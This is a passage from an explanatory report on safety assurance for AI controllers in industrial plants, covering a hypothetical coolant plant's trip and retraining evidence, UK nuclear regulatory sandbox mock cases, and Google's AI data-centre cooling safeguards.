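| The same, but 1 in 20 misleading failures affects both sensors | 2.1 |

The last row covers causes such as a technician calibrating both sensors against the same faulty thermometer. Using a different type of sensor for the trip, or having different people calibrate it, would make this less likely. Monthly checks would lower the third row to about 1.2. The assessor should check the other shared causes on the checklist in the same way, because a shared power supply could also add more risk than the whole original sum.

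### After retraining

Suppose the developers retrain the controller to use less energy, and the new version keeps the vessel at 170°C instead of 160°C. A disturbance of 10°C is then enough to set off the trip. The new version may also have faults that the old one didn't have.

| Evidence | Does it survive retraining? |
|---|---|
| Proof that the trip acts in time | Yes, if it covers every possible controller output |
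| Tests of the trip's hardware | Yes, if the hardware's working conditions stay the same |
| Proof that the limitation function enforces its limits | Yes |
| Proportion of hazards that the limitation function prevents | No, because the new controller may create different hazards |
| Demand rate of 0.1 a year | No |
| Failure rates of the sensors | Yes, if they still work in the same temperature range |

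The condition on the trip's proof can easily fail. Suppose that, to avoid unnecessary shutdowns, the engineers had set the trip at 188°C and relied on the fastest temperature rise in the old logs, 1.5°C a minute. They would have calculated a peak just under 200°C. If the new controller closed the valve completely and the limitation function failed, the vessel could heat by 4°C a minute and reach 201°C. The original proof assumed a closed valve from the start, so retraining does not affect it.

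The assessor has to measure the demand rate again. With separate sensors, yearly checks and the allowance for shared sensor failures, the plant meets its target if demands occur no more than about 0.6 times a year. Five plant-years without a demand would support a rate that low with 95% confidence, and ten plants could complete them in six months. Showing that the rate is below the earlier cautious figure of 0.26 a year would take nearly 12 plant-years without a demand.

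The operator can limit the risk during this trial by updating one plant first and going back to the old controller after the first demand. The trial then causes at most one demand, and the trip has a 1.6 in 1,000 chance of failing on it, however bad the new controller is. Updating all ten plants at once would weaken this protection, because a heatwave could cause demands at several plants before anyone could react.

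### Mock cases in the UK nuclear sandbox

In a regulatory sandbox, regulators and companies work through a realistic proposal before anyone deploys it. Britain's nuclear regulators first tried this with AI in 2023. ONR/Environment Agency's *Pilot of a regulatory sandbox on artificial intelligence in the nuclear sector* covers a robot that handles highly radioactive material in a glovebox and a tool that helps decide which structures to inspect. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) covers weld inspection and nuclear waste. Participants discussed mock assurance cases. Neither report is a formal regulatory position.

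The cases in both sandboxes centred on three claims: that the requirements are sufficiently defined, that the system meets them at first, and that it will keep meeting them. The coolant plant fits this structure well. Its temperature limit and accident target belong to the first claim, the accident calculation to the second, and the evidence about retraining to the third.

The main difference is that the coolant example uses a number that depends on how the AI performs. Participants in the pilot did not think it possible to make a numerical claim for an AI component, and worried that trying could encourage the wrong behaviour. Where a failure could have significant consequences, the pilot report advises the user to assume that the AI's probability of failure is 1.

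The participants' key change to the usual glovebox design was a containment strong enough to withstand any force the robot arm could exert in a fault. The containment then holds however often the AI fails. A mechanical stop that keeps the valve partly open could similarly protect the coolant plant, provided one fixed opening gives enough cooling in all conditions.

A trip protects less well against an AI that always fails, because each demand gives the trip another chance to fail. If the controller caused a demand every month, the coolant plant would have an accident about once every 50 years. A designer who follows the pilot's advice would therefore prefer a physical limit or need a much better trip.

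The pilot report does not clearly rule out using the logged demand rate, though. It recommends judging the whole system by its outputs, and the demand rate measures how often hazards get past the controller and the limitation function together. An operator would still have to convince the regulator that the next 30 plant-years will resemble the last 30.

The 2026 cases are more detailed. In the weld case, one AI component sorts X-ray-style images into "cleared" and "with defects", and a second decides whether each defect needs action. The target is the current industry standard, a 90% probability of detecting a defect that needs action, with 95% confidence. Detecting 29 representative defects in a row would be enough to support it.

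A mistake by either AI component can hide a defect, so the two do not back each other up. If each misses 10% of the defects that reach it, together they miss 19%. A human radiographer reviews the images with actionable defects but only a sample of the others. If the sample were 1 in 20, the radiographer would see about 5% of the defects that the AI had missed. Sampling is therefore a good way to measure how often the AI misses defects, but it does little to protect a particular weld. The developers train and test the components only on images of defects, so their tests can't measure how often the AI would reject a sound weld.

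In one of the waste cases, an AI component picks out particular items by their appearance, and a separate detector without AI then checks their gamma radiation. This diversity is useful because the detector measures something a camera can't. But the detector checks only the items the AI has identified, so it can't find the ones the AI missed. The AI currently detects about 80% of the items, while the existing manual process sends no waste to the wrong place. Checking every item for radiation, or measuring each container after sorting, would make the second layer much less dependent on the first.

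ONR describes the levels of protection in both cases as independent, but does not estimate how likely they are to fail together. It found no fundamental reason the proposals would be incompatible with existing regulation. Whether the proposals are safe enough will depend on their detailed designs.

The pilot's advice on retraining was to lock down AI algorithms and control any changes to them. The 2026 sandbox covered only models that stop learning after training. ONR adds that not every change requires complete revalidation, so operators need a way to work out which evidence a change affects. The table for the retrained coolant controller is a simple version of such an assessment.

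### Google's data-centre cooling

*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how Google has run an AI cooling controller with layered checks. Every five minutes, the system sends readings from thousands of sensors to neural networks in the cloud, which predict how different settings would affect temperature and energy use. The AI then chooses the settings that should use the least energy within its safety constraints. The control system at the data centre checks these settings against its own constraints before applying them.

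Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms. Besides the two sets of checks, the AI discards actions it is not confident about, and the system monitors for violations and switches to a neutral state if one occurs. Conventional rules can take over through a gradual transfer, and staff can override the AI at any time. The cloud and the data centre also communicate constantly. Google also restricted the AI to a narrower operating range than it could have used, giving up some energy savings for safety.

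The local constraints do the same job as the coolant plant's limitation function. The conventional rules are a fallback, but they are not equivalent to the hardwired trip, because they keep running the cooling system instead of shutting anything down. This may be reasonable for a data centre, where overheating mainly threatens equipment and service.

Gamble and Gao do not report how often the local system rejected an action, how often the rules took over, or whether the local checks use different sensors from the AI. The layers they describe are sensible, but without these details there is no evidence for a figure like the coolant plant's 0.1 demands a year.

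Later discussion has focused more on energy than on safety. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018), the earlier version, which made recommendations to staff, had saved around 40% of cooling energy. Gamble and Gao give about 30% for the autonomous version. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that the 40% claim was criticised for lacking peer review and reproducibility. It also cites a better-documented result for Google's data centres, a 17.9% cut in cost from a controller that plans ahead using a model of the plant. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that published savings are not always comparable. A review of the wider field, *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), finds that evidence from deployment has not kept up with the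 algorithms.

The most detailed public follow-up, *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022), describes using a similar algorithm to cool other buildings, a university campus and a commercial complex, for three months each. Reinforcement learning trains a controller by rewarding good results. The new controller used 9% less energy than the conventional one at one site and 13% less at the other, and it stayed within its limits about as consistently. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count Google's own system as a confirmed example of reinforcement learning because there is no public primary source for it.

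The controller had to respect 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on future sensor readings. It could guarantee that it met the action constraints, but it relied on its own predictions to meet the sensor constraints. A wrong prediction could therefore make an action look both efficient and safe. The building's conventional control system provided a separate check and could change an action before carrying it out.

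Luo and colleagues also found that good predictions on old data could be misleading. The conventional controller had rarely varied some settings, so a model could ignore them and still predict the controller's results accurately, but it would be useless for choosing new settings.

Temperature sensors in the buildings drifted over time, and their readings jumped when someone recalibrated them. The AI learned to compensate for some of these errors, but a conventional guard that compares the same reading with a fixed limit would not. This is another reason to give a guard its own sensor and to check that sensor regularly.

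Luo and colleagues retrained their controller every day. Over 30 years, a plant doing this would go through about 11,000 versions, and none would build up a useful record of its own. So an assessor would have to treat the logged demand rate as evidence about the retraining process, and could rely on it only while the process, the plant and the kind of data the plant produces stayed much the same.
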